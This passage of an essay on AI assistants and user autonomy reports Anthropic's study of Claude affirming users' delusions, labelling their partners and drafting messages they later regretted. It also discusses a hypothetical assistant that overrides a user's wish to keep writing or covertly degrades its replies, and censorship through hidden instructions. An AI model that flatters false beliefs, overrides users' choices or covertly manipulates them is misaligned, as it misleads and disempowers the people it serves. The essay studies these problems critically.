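| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | None detected |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Although these rates are low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one conversation in 300, and distortion potential generally rose with it. The researchers think immediate safety should come before empowerment for users in acute crisis.

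Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows a figure closer to 9.5 per cent. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

In severe cases of potential reality distortion, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or were prophets. In cases involving value judgements, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In cases involving actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes specifying how many hours to wait before sending them.

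Most of these users got what they asked for. They wanted to know whether they were wrong or what they should say, and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic attributes the problem to people giving up their judgement and "Claude obliging rather than redirecting". But redirecting can also override the user's preference, if the assistant keeps asking what they want to say until they give up and write the message themselves.

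### Signs that distortion had occurred

The researchers call distortion *actualised* when it appears to have happened, and they set a different standard for each of the three kinds. Reality distortion counts as actualised if the user adopted a false belief or acted on one. The rate of 0.048 per cent comes to roughly 720 conversations. In one group of about 50, people had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

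A conversation counted as action distortion only if the user acted because of the assistant and then expressed regret or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgement. About 270 conversations met this standard. Many of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These cases are much better evidence of distortion than a rating of the potential for distortion, because the users themselves disowned their actions.

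Similarly, the standard for value judgements required the user to adopt a moral view from the assistant and later reject it because of where it came from. This is close to Christman's later test, in which people disown a desire after reviewing its history, except that here they must do so before the conversation ends. Users who adopted Claude's moral outlook and were happy with it would not count, and neither would those who regretted it a week later and never told Claude. Finding no cases therefore doesn't rule out there being many. The researchers also had no confirmed example to test this classifier on.

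### Approval ratings

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which about 80 per cent had a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it received a thumbs up more often than average.

Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs of actualised value judgement or action distortion. This is partly due to the definitions, since users usually received those labels for expressing regret. The result for value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers couldn't test that classifier on a confirmed case. Users who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, still gave above-average ratings. Ratings are a poor way to detect this problem, since people who don't know they have been misled have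 no reason to complain.

The overall comparison may exaggerate how much users liked the conversations with distortion potential. Thumbs-up rates for all conversations rose from 76 per cent in October 2024 to 84 per cent a year later, and distortion potential became more common over the same period. Pooling the months would make these conversations look more popular even if users in any given month liked them no better than other conversations. This could explain a gap of up to about four percentage points, the difference between the highest monthly rate and the overall average. The ratings also can't show whether the same people would have preferred a different reply.

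Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, a program that learns from human judgements to score replies. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would discourage disempowering replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such replies and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large samples. As the samples grew, the share of disempowering replies among those picked would have risen if the model tended to score them higher than other replies and fallen if it scored them lower, but it barely changed.

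On these deliberately difficult prompts, the preference model neither caused much harm nor corrected it. But another Claude model decided which replies were disempowering. When a user asked for a value judgement, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while refusing, asking for consent or turning the question back to the user did not. The researchers found that this grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who used its labels to train an assistant against disempowering replies might teach it to respect people's judgement, or only to add a disclaimer.

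### Two explanations for the approval

Sharma and colleagues leave two explanations open. Short-term approval may be misleading, because people like replies they will later regret following. Or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", in which case people like being told what to do and would still like it after careful thought.

The choice between them matters for paternalism. If approval is misleading, users' own later judgement gives a developer reason to give less weight to their ratings. If people have a settled wish to defer, an assistant that keeps handing decisions back denies them something they want on reflection, which is hard paternalism even if the developer calls it empowerment. Both could be true of the same person. Someone might happily let an assistant choose the wording of a birthday message but regret letting it decide whether to end their marriage.

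The ratings fit both explanations, just as the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people again after they had lived with the results.

### What people report later

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, comes close to this. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned to answer more questions.

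Of those who had discussed a problem, 76 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 per cent of the control group. They followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial suggestions. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. Discussing a problem also brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over chatting about hobbies.

Participants were strikingly willing to follow the assistant's advice, with little sign that it helped and no sign of widespread harm. The results don't settle whether people regretted following it, because someone can feel worse after leaving a partner and still be certain it was right, or feel better and wish they had made the decision themselves. The trial also involved a single conversation and filtered out harmful replies, whereas many of the severe cases in Anthropic's data ran to dozens or hundreds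 of exchanges.

*Guidance Source Matters* (2025) measured regret, but only immediately after a data-analysis task. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's median regret at relying on guidance was 5 when it was attributed to an AI, 2 when it was attributed to an expert or a group of analysts, and 3.5 when no source was named. People who felt more confident also reported less regret. So people may regret taking advice partly because it came from an AI, and not only because it led them away from what they valued.

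Waiting longer is also a problem because using an assistant may change the preferences people later report. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable consulting a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those who used an ordinary chatbot or one with memory had become less comfortable with human advisers, but those who used one personalised using a survey had not.

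*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, they reported whether they would choose to talk to an AI or a person about personal issues. The main finding was that preferences shifted even when people had not chosen AI support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is named after its main finding. The research included a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults. Those assigned to an AI discussed questionable decisions with it, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, while a control group had no conversations.

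Later approval may therefore be sincere and still be partly a product of months of deferring. A settled wish to defer would be easier to recognise if people had it before they used an assistant much, or still had it after a break. Researchers have begun to arrange such breaks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) started with 2,895 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned some of them to stop. A follow-up two weeks after the final survey measured how much they were using AI again. Those who went back may have endorsed their old habits or failed to change them, so researchers studying regret would still need to ask them which it was.

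It isn't clear how long researchers should wait before asking. The five-week experiment behind *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found no measurable rise in dependency in either group, so the researchers surveyed 114 participants again a year later to see what predicted problematic use.

### Acting on the labels

Suppose a developer programmed its assistant to respond differently whenever a classifier detected severe reality distortion potential. Assume that the classifier catches 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other conversations. These error rates are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic's study. If 0.076 per cent of conversations are true cases, a million conversations would divide as follows:

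| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential present | 760 | 684 |
| Severe potential absent | 999,240 | 9,992 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,676 |

Only 684 of the 10,676 flags, or about 6.4 per cent, would be right. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one conversation, but there are so many ordinary conversations that its mistakes far outnumber the true cases.

Anthropic's system can't have wrongly given a severe rating for reality distortion potential to 1 per cent of all conversations, because it gave that rating to only 0.076 per cent of them. But even a much lower error rate would matter. If it wrongly gave the rating to one conversation in 2,000, about 500 of the 760 severe ratings in every million conversations would be mistakes, and only about a third would be correct. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare.

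Flags would be more reliable if the search covered only topics where problems are common. With the same illustrative error rates, and a true rate of 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 89 per cent of flags would be right. But they would be more reliable because each flag would mean less, since the 8 per cent includes moderate potential of any kind, which could be a single piece of overconfident advice.

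The study mislabeled some conversations. Its classifier for users who submitted to Claude's authority also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". The study also labeled long role-plays about fictional characters in crisis as showing moderate vulnerability. An assistant that acted on the vulnerability label might keep interrupting a novelist to ask whether they were safe.

Correctly labelling a conversation as having action distortion potential doesn't show that the user's wish is distorted. Of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential, only about 270, or 2 per cent, contained signs that the user had acted and regretted it. If Claude had refused to write messages or make plans in all 13,172, it would have refused about 48 people who expressed no such regret for every one who did. Some of the 48 probably regretted acting but didn't tell Claude, though the study can't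 show how many.

Anthropic suggests studying each user's conversations over time instead of single exchanges, so that safeguards can respond to sustained patterns. This would help distinguish someone who asks for help with one difficult message from someone who has stopped making decisions alone. It would also require the company to link each user's conversations about their marriage, health and finances over many months, even for users who turn out to have no problem.

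## Whether being right about users gives developers authority over them

Daniel, a hypothetical translator in his forties, is healthy, sober and not in crisis. Most nights he works on a novel with an AI assistant until about two in the morning. The developer correctly predicts that he would rather stop at midnight. Daniel wishes he could stop, dislikes how the habit crept up on him, and says when rested that he should have gone to bed. He has never asked anyone to enforce a bedtime. At midnight the assistant says it is ending the session for his own good. He types that he wants to carry on, but it ends the session anyway.

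If accuracy were enough, the developer could defend this as follows:

1. Stopping at midnight is better for Daniel by his own standards.
2. The developer knows this.
3. Anyone who knows what is better for a person may make that person do it.
4. Therefore the developer may end the session.

The facts of the case make the first two statements true, so everything depends on the third.

### Knowing better and being in charge

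In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring power from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical knowledge. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, gives the example of a nutritionist who knows that a diet would be good for someone but may not force them to follow it.

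Estlund accepts that experts exist. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his view, explains that he is unconvinced by democrats who say that political questions have no true answers, or that everyone knows the answers equally well. He objects to rule by experts because people can reasonably fail to recognise them. If knowledge gave a right to rule, those who held the true religion could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted it. He therefore requires a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the views of the crazy and the vicious but includes those of many people who are wrong. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to a proposal to give economists more votes. He thinks the proposal is defeated if some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists would govern better, and he believes some could.

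If Daniel doubts that a software company knows when he should sleep, he is mistaken, but his doubt is reasonable because he can't inspect the prediction and knows that companies have spent years designing products to keep people awake. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund also denies that knowing better can by itself justify coercing someone. That point fits this case more closely than a claim about authority does, because the assistant shuts Daniel out rather than trying to give him a duty to go to bed.

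The question of what makes someone boss can have a good answer, as Estlund argues in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006). He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because the procedure tends to get things right. Accuracy therefore matters as a feature of a procedure that people have reason to accept, but Daniel got no hearing and had no way to appeal.

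Brennan favours giving more political power to the knowledgeable. He avoids the fallacy of inferring authority from knowledge by arguing instead that ignorant voters are incompetent and so should not hold power over other people. A developer can't use this argument to overrule Daniel at midnight, because Daniel is exercising power only over himself.

### Speaking for the real self

As with the angry email, a developer might deny that it overruled anyone. It could argue that Daniel really wants to stop and that doing what a person wants is not coercion, so there is nothing to justify.

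Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* describes how the wish to be one's own master can turn into a justification for coercion. People notice that a person can be a slave to passion, so they divide the person into a higher self that reasons and a lower self driven by impulse. Somebody else then claims to know what the higher self wants and forces the lower self to comply, in the name of freedom.

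Berlin accepts that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, and may even "enlarge the scope of my liberty". But he attacks the further claim that they have therefore chosen what they are forced to do. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a person would choose if they were different as what they actually choose.

Daniel's case is harder for Berlin than Berlin's own examples of states and churches that invent a will for their members, because Daniel himself says at breakfast that he should have stopped. But people can wish to stop without asking anyone to stop them. Someone who wishes they drank less can still object to a barman who pours their glass away. The premise about coercion is false even though the premise about Daniel's preference is true.

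The wording changes what the developer has to defend. A company that records "we ended the session although he objected" admits that it overrode the user and must show that the benefit justified doing so. If it instead records "we helped him do what he wanted", it acknowledges nothing that needs justifying, and it will count every objection as a success in its figures.

Berlin's warning is about tyranny, which is far more serious than a forced bedtime. He also concedes that a clever enough ruler could twist the simpler idea of liberty, being left alone, in the same way. Still, feeling understood can make people less wary of control. In another version of the lecture, Berlin describes the thought that if the people who govern me "understand my interests", it hardly matters how far they pry into my life. An assistant that remembers every chapter of Daniel's novel could easily make him feel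 understood.

### Serving a person's own reasons

Joseph Raz thought that accuracy could help to justify authority, under certain conditions. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

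1. The person would conform better to the reasons that apply to them by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so.
2. On this matter, it is more important to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the person's reasons.

If all three hold, the person has a duty to follow the directive, which replaces their own weighing of the reasons it covers. For example, a sensible walker crossing tidal sands with a local guide turns back when the guide says to, rather than weighing the order against their own guess about the tide.

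The developer meets the first condition if Daniel would sleep better by following its advice. Whether it meets the third depends on how it chose midnight. If it weighed sleep against the pleasure and progress that Daniel gets from writing, it was at least trying to serve his reasons. If its lawyers picked midnight for every user, it fails the condition, even if midnight happens to suit him.

Accuracy can't satisfy the second condition, because that condition concerns the value of deciding for oneself. Raz thought that people are "part creators of their own moral world", who make some things valuable for themselves by taking up projects and commitments. People give up little of that role when they let a pharmacist work out a dose. But Daniel's novel is such a project, and deciding how much sleep to give up for it is part of deciding how seriously to take it, even if he decides badly. The developer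 could argue that the value lies in writing the book, not in choosing when to go to bed. That is plausible for one night, but less so for a rule that shapes every evening for a year.

Suppose instead that after midnight the assistant made its replies slower and duller until Daniel lost interest and went to bed. Every prediction might still be right. But Raz wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", and Daniel can't judge an authority that he doesn't know is acting on him. He would probably blame the novel for his boredom. Kirby shows that Raz's writings conflict over whether people must believe that an authority meets the conditions, and some passages suggest that their disbelief doesn't matter. Even on that reading, the dull replies contain no directive that Daniel could follow, so they can't be an exercise of authority in Raz's sense.

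The same is partly true of the open version. Raz's account best supports an assistant that says "stop now" and whose advice Daniel has good reason to take. Locking him out when he refuses needs a further argument. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* objects that Raz's first condition is an inadequate test of political legitimacy. The condition works better for a narrow service whose record people can check. Daniel, for example, could check whether following the advice had left him better off.

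### Saving people from themselves

Sarah Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, gives the fullest defence of the developer's action, though she is defending laws. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often defeat their own goals through errors in thinking.
2. Education and incentives leave many of these errors uncorrected.
3. Preventing a gravely harmful choice that comes from such an error is permissible when the person gains more from it than it costs, counting every cost.
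4. Therefore it is sometimes permissible to coerce a competent adult for that adult's own good.

Conly imagines sitting next to someone who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She tells him what it is, he doesn't believe her, and she pulls his arm away. Hardly anyone would question her authority to do that. Conly thinks many everyday choices are essentially the same, because people "sort of know" the facts without grasping them. She would ban cigarettes. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults still smoked despite decades of education and high prices, and most of them probably wished they didn't.

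Conly also rejects the boundary that protects most competent adults from interference. She finds no natural line between informed and uninformed choices, or between pricing something out of reach and forbidding it. She calls the balance of benefits and costs, including psychological ones, "the only determinant of acceptability". On this view, Daniel has to show that the override does more harm than good, and pointing out that he is competent isn't enough to defeat it.

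He may be able to. Knowing what he prefers doesn't tell the developer what he will do once it locks him out. Suppose that going to bed at midnight is worth 10 units to him, and that a forced ending costs him 4 in irritation and lost ideas. If *s* is the chance that he then goes to bed, his expected gain is:

10*s* − 4

This is positive only if *s* is above 0.4. If he opens a rival assistant on two nights out of three and spends those nights explaining his plot to it, the developer has judged his preference correctly and still left him worse off. Neither problem arises in the antifreeze case, because the man will die if he drinks the antifreeze and he has no second bottle.

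Conly entrusts this power to a democratically elected government. Everyone shares the weaknesses she describes, so she doesn't think they suggest that "one group should have power over others". A developer's staff have these weaknesses too. One could answer that if only benefits and harms matter, a company that can do more good than harm should also be free to intervene. But the harms can depend on who intervenes. Conly expects private interference to be chaotic and inefficient, and Daniel could hardly plan his evenings if his assistant, his phone and his word processor each enforced a different bedtime.

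### The insult of an accurate judgement

Jonathan Quong's objection to paternalism applies even when an intervention works. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he argues that paternalism rests on a negative judgement of a person's ability to pursue their own interests. Treating adults as if they lacked that ability diminishes their moral status as free and equal citizens, so paternalism is presumptively wrong, though large enough benefits can justify it. In Daniel's case, the developer judges that he can't manage his own bedtime and acts on that judgement despite what he says.

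Critics answer that a well-supported belief about someone's willpower can't be an insult just because it is unflattering. People's equal moral status does not depend on their having equal willpower. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, adds that Quong's account makes impossible demands, given that we have a duty to reduce wrongness.

Quong's argument is more convincing if the wrong lies in what the developer does with the belief. A friend may think that Daniel is hopeless about sleep and tell him so. If the friend then takes his laptop away, Daniel can fairly complain that the friend gave his answer no weight. He could fairly make the same complaint about the assistant, even if the developer's belief about him is accurate.

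Quong also discusses Steven Wall's example of a friend who offers someone $50 to visit a natural park and a state that offers everyone a subsidy to do the same. Quong finds the friend's offer easier to justify, because the friend knows the person, while the state treats every citizen as needing a bribe to appreciate nature. One can also argue the opposite, since a law that makes everyone wear seat belts singles nobody out and so shames nobody.

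Personalised software fits neither side of this comparison. A rule that ended every session at midnight would not single anyone out, but it would also stop a nurse who works nights. A system that studies each user can spare the nurse and stop Daniel, but only by judging Daniel himself, so if Quong is right about the insult, greater accuracy makes it more personal.

Fox (2019) argues in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism* that genuine concern softens the insult and partly excuses the paternalist. People who work for a developer may well feel this concern. But an excuse only reduces blame and doesn't give them a right to act paternalistically. The excuse is also weaker if the company saves money each time Daniel goes to bed.

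### Power that nobody checks

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, has a different objection. He thinks freedom requires the absence of *domination*, which is being subject to someone's power to interfere without controlling that power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that the Romans considered a slave unfree "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". In an interview with Persuasion, he says that being free meant having no boss, even a kindly one.

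Applied to the assistant, the argument is:

1. A person is less free when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if the power is never used or always used kindly.
2. The developer can end, slow or alter Daniel's sessions, and he has no control over when it does so.
3. Therefore Daniel is less free, including on the nights when the assistant lets him write until two.

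IEET's *Freedom* illustrates the contrast with Berlin by imagining choices as doors. Berlin's freedom from interference requires that the doors open when pushed. Pettit also requires that there be no doorkeeper whose goodwill a person depends on. Visitors depend on a doorkeeper's goodwill even if he judges every one of them correctly, so the developer's accuracy does not answer this objection. Daniel now objects less to midnight itself than to the company's power to change the hour, or to sell the product to someone who cares less about his sleep.

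Pettit is concerned with a standard range of choices, and losing access to one writing tool affects only a small part of Daniel's life. The loss would affect more of his life if the same assistant also handled his post, bank account and medical appointments. Pettit reports that Niko Kolodny, though sympathetic to republicanism, has challenged the role it gives non-domination in deciding what the state should do. Other critics observe that the people who provide any outside check on power could misuse their own, so nobody could ever be wholly free of domination. This point helps a developer somewhat, because the aim then becomes to reduce the developer's uncontrolled power, and users' ability to leave easily already reduces it.

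### Whether users can simply leave

A company might say that this political philosophy doesn't apply to it. States need political legitimacy because people can't escape their decisions, whereas users can leave a private service whenever they like. On this view, a developer needs no political legitimacy to end a session at midnight, just as a café needs none to set its closing time.

This argument has considerable force. Some people would happily choose an assistant that closes early, and forcing every company to serve Daniel until two would restrict other people's freedom. But a company that doesn't need a state's kind of legitimacy can still need another justification. A barman who secretly waters the drinks for his customers' health can't defend himself by saying they could have gone to another pub. John Locke held that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, and Estlund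 replies that nobody can consent without realising it. Similarly, Daniel has not agreed to be locked out of the assistant just by using it.

How easily Daniel can leave is also a matter of degree. He has eighteen months of drafts and character notes in the product, and it has adapted to how he likes to work. Suppose that moving would take him twenty hours, and that each forced ending is as bad for him as losing fifteen minutes. The developer could then lock him out up to eighty times before moving became worthwhile, so his staying is weak evidence that he approves. If a good export tool cut the move to two hours, the figure would drop to eight. A company that defends its decisions by saying users can leave therefore has some control over whether that is true. Leaving is no remedy for the dull replies, because Daniel doesn't know they give him a reason to leave.

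Scale weakens the comparison with a café, although it doesn't make it harder for any one user to leave. A bedtime rule that was right for 99 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 would have been wrong for five million people, and losing a few thousand of them would hardly have affected OpenAI.

Users who want to leave also need a different model to switch to. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann's *Position* (2026) describes a market with high barriers to entry, dominated by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. Ball and Hackemann point out that even complete information about a model is of little help to someone who has no alternative. They also expect some providers to apply the strictest country's rules to all their users, because adapting a model to each region is expensive.

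Companies could all adopt the same rule ending sessions at midnight without any agreement, because they fear the same lawsuits. Similar policies aren't always suspicious, since every carmaker fits seat belts for good reason. A technically skilled user could also run a freely downloadable model at home, where no developer can end the session. But if every major assistant stopped at midnight, most people couldn't avoid the rule by switching to another one.

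### What the developer stands to gain

A developer whose judgements about users are all accurate still chooses which ones to act on. Suppose a perfect system identifies a thousand users who, like Daniel, stay up later than they really want to, and another thousand who lose heart and abandon projects sooner than they really want to. A company that charges a flat monthly fee saves on computing if it encourages the first group to go to bed, and spends more if it encourages the second to keep working. A company that earns money from advertising has the opposite incentive. Each could act only on the group that suits it and still be right about every person, so someone who checked the predictions one by one would find no errors.

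| The developer's interest | Wishes it has a motive to call distorted | Wishes it has a motive to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, where more use brings in more money | Leaving, taking a break or closing an account | Staying for one more chapter |
| Running costs, where users pay a flat fee | Long sessions and requests for long answers | Short visits |
| Liability | Talking about distress or asking for risky advice | Accepting a referral elsewhere |
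| Reputation | Attachments that would look bad in a newspaper | Uses that the company could put in an advertisement |

These interests can conflict. Fear of a lawsuit might lead a company to end Daniel's session while its advertising team wanted to prolong it, but there is no reason to expect a compromise to end the session at the best hour for him. Sometimes a company's interest and the user's coincide, as when someone who sleeps well keeps paying for the subscription.

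A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a developer's judgement, not proof that it is biased. But outsiders rarely see how a company chose what its system looks for, so they can't easily check. This strengthens Estlund's objection, because a user who knows that the developer profits from a finding has an obvious and reasonable ground to doubt it. It also bears on Raz's third condition. If the company looks only for distortions that are cheap to correct, its own costs have partly determined which of the user's reasons it will serve.

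### The same methods as tools of censorship

A system that can override people for their own good could also be used for other purposes. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use because they make a model follow whatever values someone specifies, regardless of whose values they are. Progress in alignment therefore also improves the tools for *censorship*, which they understand as making information inaccessible, and *manipulation*, such as giving users slanted answers without their knowledge.

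Besides the training feedback, hidden instructions and classifiers that shape a model's replies, they point to the text it first learns from. Filtering that text has the deepest effect but takes enormous resources. Changing the hidden instructions is quick and takes few resources, but has a shallower effect.

Ball and Hackemann's evidence includes reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. They also discuss Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok. The changes that followed apparently came from Grok's hidden instructions.

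Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Openly ending Daniel's session out of honest concern for his sleep meets neither condition. Dulling his replies to save on computing costs, under a policy the company privately describes as wellbeing, comes close to meeting the second.

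Most of their cases involve governments or owners who wanted to control political speech, and none shows anyone using a wellbeing feature to do so. But a wellbeing feature could easily be used that way. A classifier that treats late-night agitation as a sign that Daniel's wish to continue isn't his own could treat his wish to read about a banned protest the same way, and the message on his screen would still say that he needed rest.

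Ball and Hackemann themselves set out several of the replies to the general argument. A government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done. Courts and legislation offer some protection in liberal democracies, although this varies by country, and the US constitution may protect a private company that slants its own model. At the other extreme, some would halt alignment research. They compare models to Microsoft Word, which nobody expects to inspect every document, and regard *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, as insurance for users' freedom.

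Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment because unaligned models can also do serious harm. They cite reports of suicides linked to missing or faulty safeguards. They want independent audits of how companies align their models, a market with real alternatives, and a public that knows what to look for.

Their argument also gives a reason to be wary of accuracy. A system that could tell exactly when Daniel was tired and easily led would help a developer who wanted him to sleep, but it would equally help an advertiser who wanted him to stay or a government that wanted him to stop reading.

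## Deciding who else could judge

A developer can be right about Daniel's bedtime without being entitled to enforce it, and it gains more from some judgments about users' wishes than from others. Someone else may be better placed to judge when a wish like his is distorted. The candidates are users themselves, clinicians and other experts, panels of the public, legislatures and regulators, courts, and outside auditors.

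Whoever judges needs to know something about the individual user, because nobody can tell from the length of a session whether the person is enjoying it. They also need to be independent enough that the developer's costs and profits don't sway them. Someone should be accountable for mistakes, by paying for them or at least correcting them. Because popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, a judge who can't handle that many cases will in practice leave most decisions to the software.

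| Candidate | Knowledge of the user | Independence from the developer | Accountability for error | Ability to act at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | High, except about habits they don't notice | High, unless the product has shaped what they want | They live with the result | High, since each handles one case |
| Clinicians and expert advisers | High if they examine the person, none if they only advise the company | Depends on who appoints them | A treating doctor can lose their licence, but an adviser risks little | Low for single cases, high for general advice |
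| Public panels | None about individuals | Partial, as the developer often sets the questions | Almost none | High for general rules |
| Legislatures and regulators | None about individuals | Usually high, though they have interests of their own | Elections and judicial review, where these exist | High for general rules |
| Courts | High, once they have heard evidence | High | Published reasons and appeals | Very low |
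| Outside auditors | Limited to samples and test accounts | Depends on who pays | Reputation, and sometimes legal penalties | Moderate |

Apart from users, the candidates who can learn the most about a person can handle the fewest cases, so one option is to divide the work. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for "many legitimate centers of oversight". They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them pursue their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets those goals. Dividing the work suits claims that mix facts with a norm, such as "Ruth's late nights are distorted". An auditor could measure how long the chatbot's farewells keep Ruth talking without judging how she should spend her evenings. But when several bodies share a decision, each can blame the others for a bad one.

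Users have the strongest claim to be the first judges of their own preferences. Daniel knows whether he has to work tomorrow and how the chapter is going, and he is the one who will be tired. But the users Claude had misled still rated it highly, and some people are too ill to recognise a mistake. Doctors have had to decide when this inability justifies taking a decision away from someone.

### How medicine decides who can choose

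In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for adults who may be unable to decide for themselves. It presumes that a person has capacity, and anyone who thinks otherwise must establish that the person lacks it. They must first take every practicable step to help the person decide. The Act's official notes suggest finding somewhere the person feels comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because they made an unwise decision.

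The test concerns how people decide. It requires them to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. If they can't do one of these things, they lack capacity only if the cause is an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the working of the mind or brain. According to Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an assessment covers a specific decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be unable to manage his investments but able to say where he wants to live.

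If someone does lack capacity, others must act in their best interests and choose the least restrictive option. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that an independent advocate must also take part in decisions about serious medical treatment or a long move into hospital or a care home if the person has no family or friends to represent them. Disputes can go through informal meetings and complaints procedures, and a specialist court, the Court of Protection, can settle them.

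In 2015 that court heard the case of a woman who had damaged her kidneys in an overdose and was refusing dialysis. She said that her life had lost its sparkle and that she did not want to grow old without it. The hospital argued that she lacked the capacity to refuse. The judge held that the hospital had not proved this, but acknowledged that many people would think her decision unwise and some immoral. The hospital could not treat her against her will, and she died.

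The assessor's own values can affect the test. A doctor who finds a choice appalling can say that the patient failed to "weigh" the information, when the patient weighed it differently. A developer does something similar when it dismisses a user's answer for repeating a wish already judged inauthentic. But the hospital, unlike the developer, had to defend its reasoning before a judge who heard the other side.

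### Predicting what a silent patient would want

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined the results of 16 studies and found that people who decide for patients predicted the patients' preferences correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on material about the individual patient, such as their own writing.

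Nathaniel Sharadin objects that even an accurate statistical prediction may be the wrong kind of basis for such a decision. If 80 per cent of women over seventy in some region would refuse a ventilator, that figure contains nothing about this particular woman's reasons. Defenders can reply that relatives also guess, and often project their own wishes onto the patient. A patient could also authorise the predictor in advance, and doctors could treat its output as one piece of evidence to discuss with the family.

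The case for the predictor is that it may predict an unconscious patient's wishes more accurately than biased relatives do. That doesn't justify overruling a patient who is awake and has thought about the decision, even though patients also misjudge what they will want. Doctors have to choose between guesses when a patient is unconscious, but a conscious patient can give an answer that has authority because it is theirs, even if it is a poor forecast.

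Most chatbot users, like conscious patients, can be asked what they want. If an assistant predicts that someone will regret an email, it can ask them, so the main reason for using a predictor in medicine, that the patient can't answer, doesn't apply. It does apply when the user is out of reach. If an assistant is rebooking a cancelled flight at three in the morning while the user is asleep, a good prediction of whether they would prefer an early departure or a cheap one is better than a random choice, and it doesn't override a choice the user has made.

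### What carries over to a chatbot

Developers could adopt several parts of the medical model on their own. They could presume that adults are able to decide for themselves, and accept the burden of showing otherwise. They could judge each wish separately, since a user with a delusion about his neighbours may still know what he wants for dinner. Before setting a wish aside, they could give the user any missing facts or time to reconsider.

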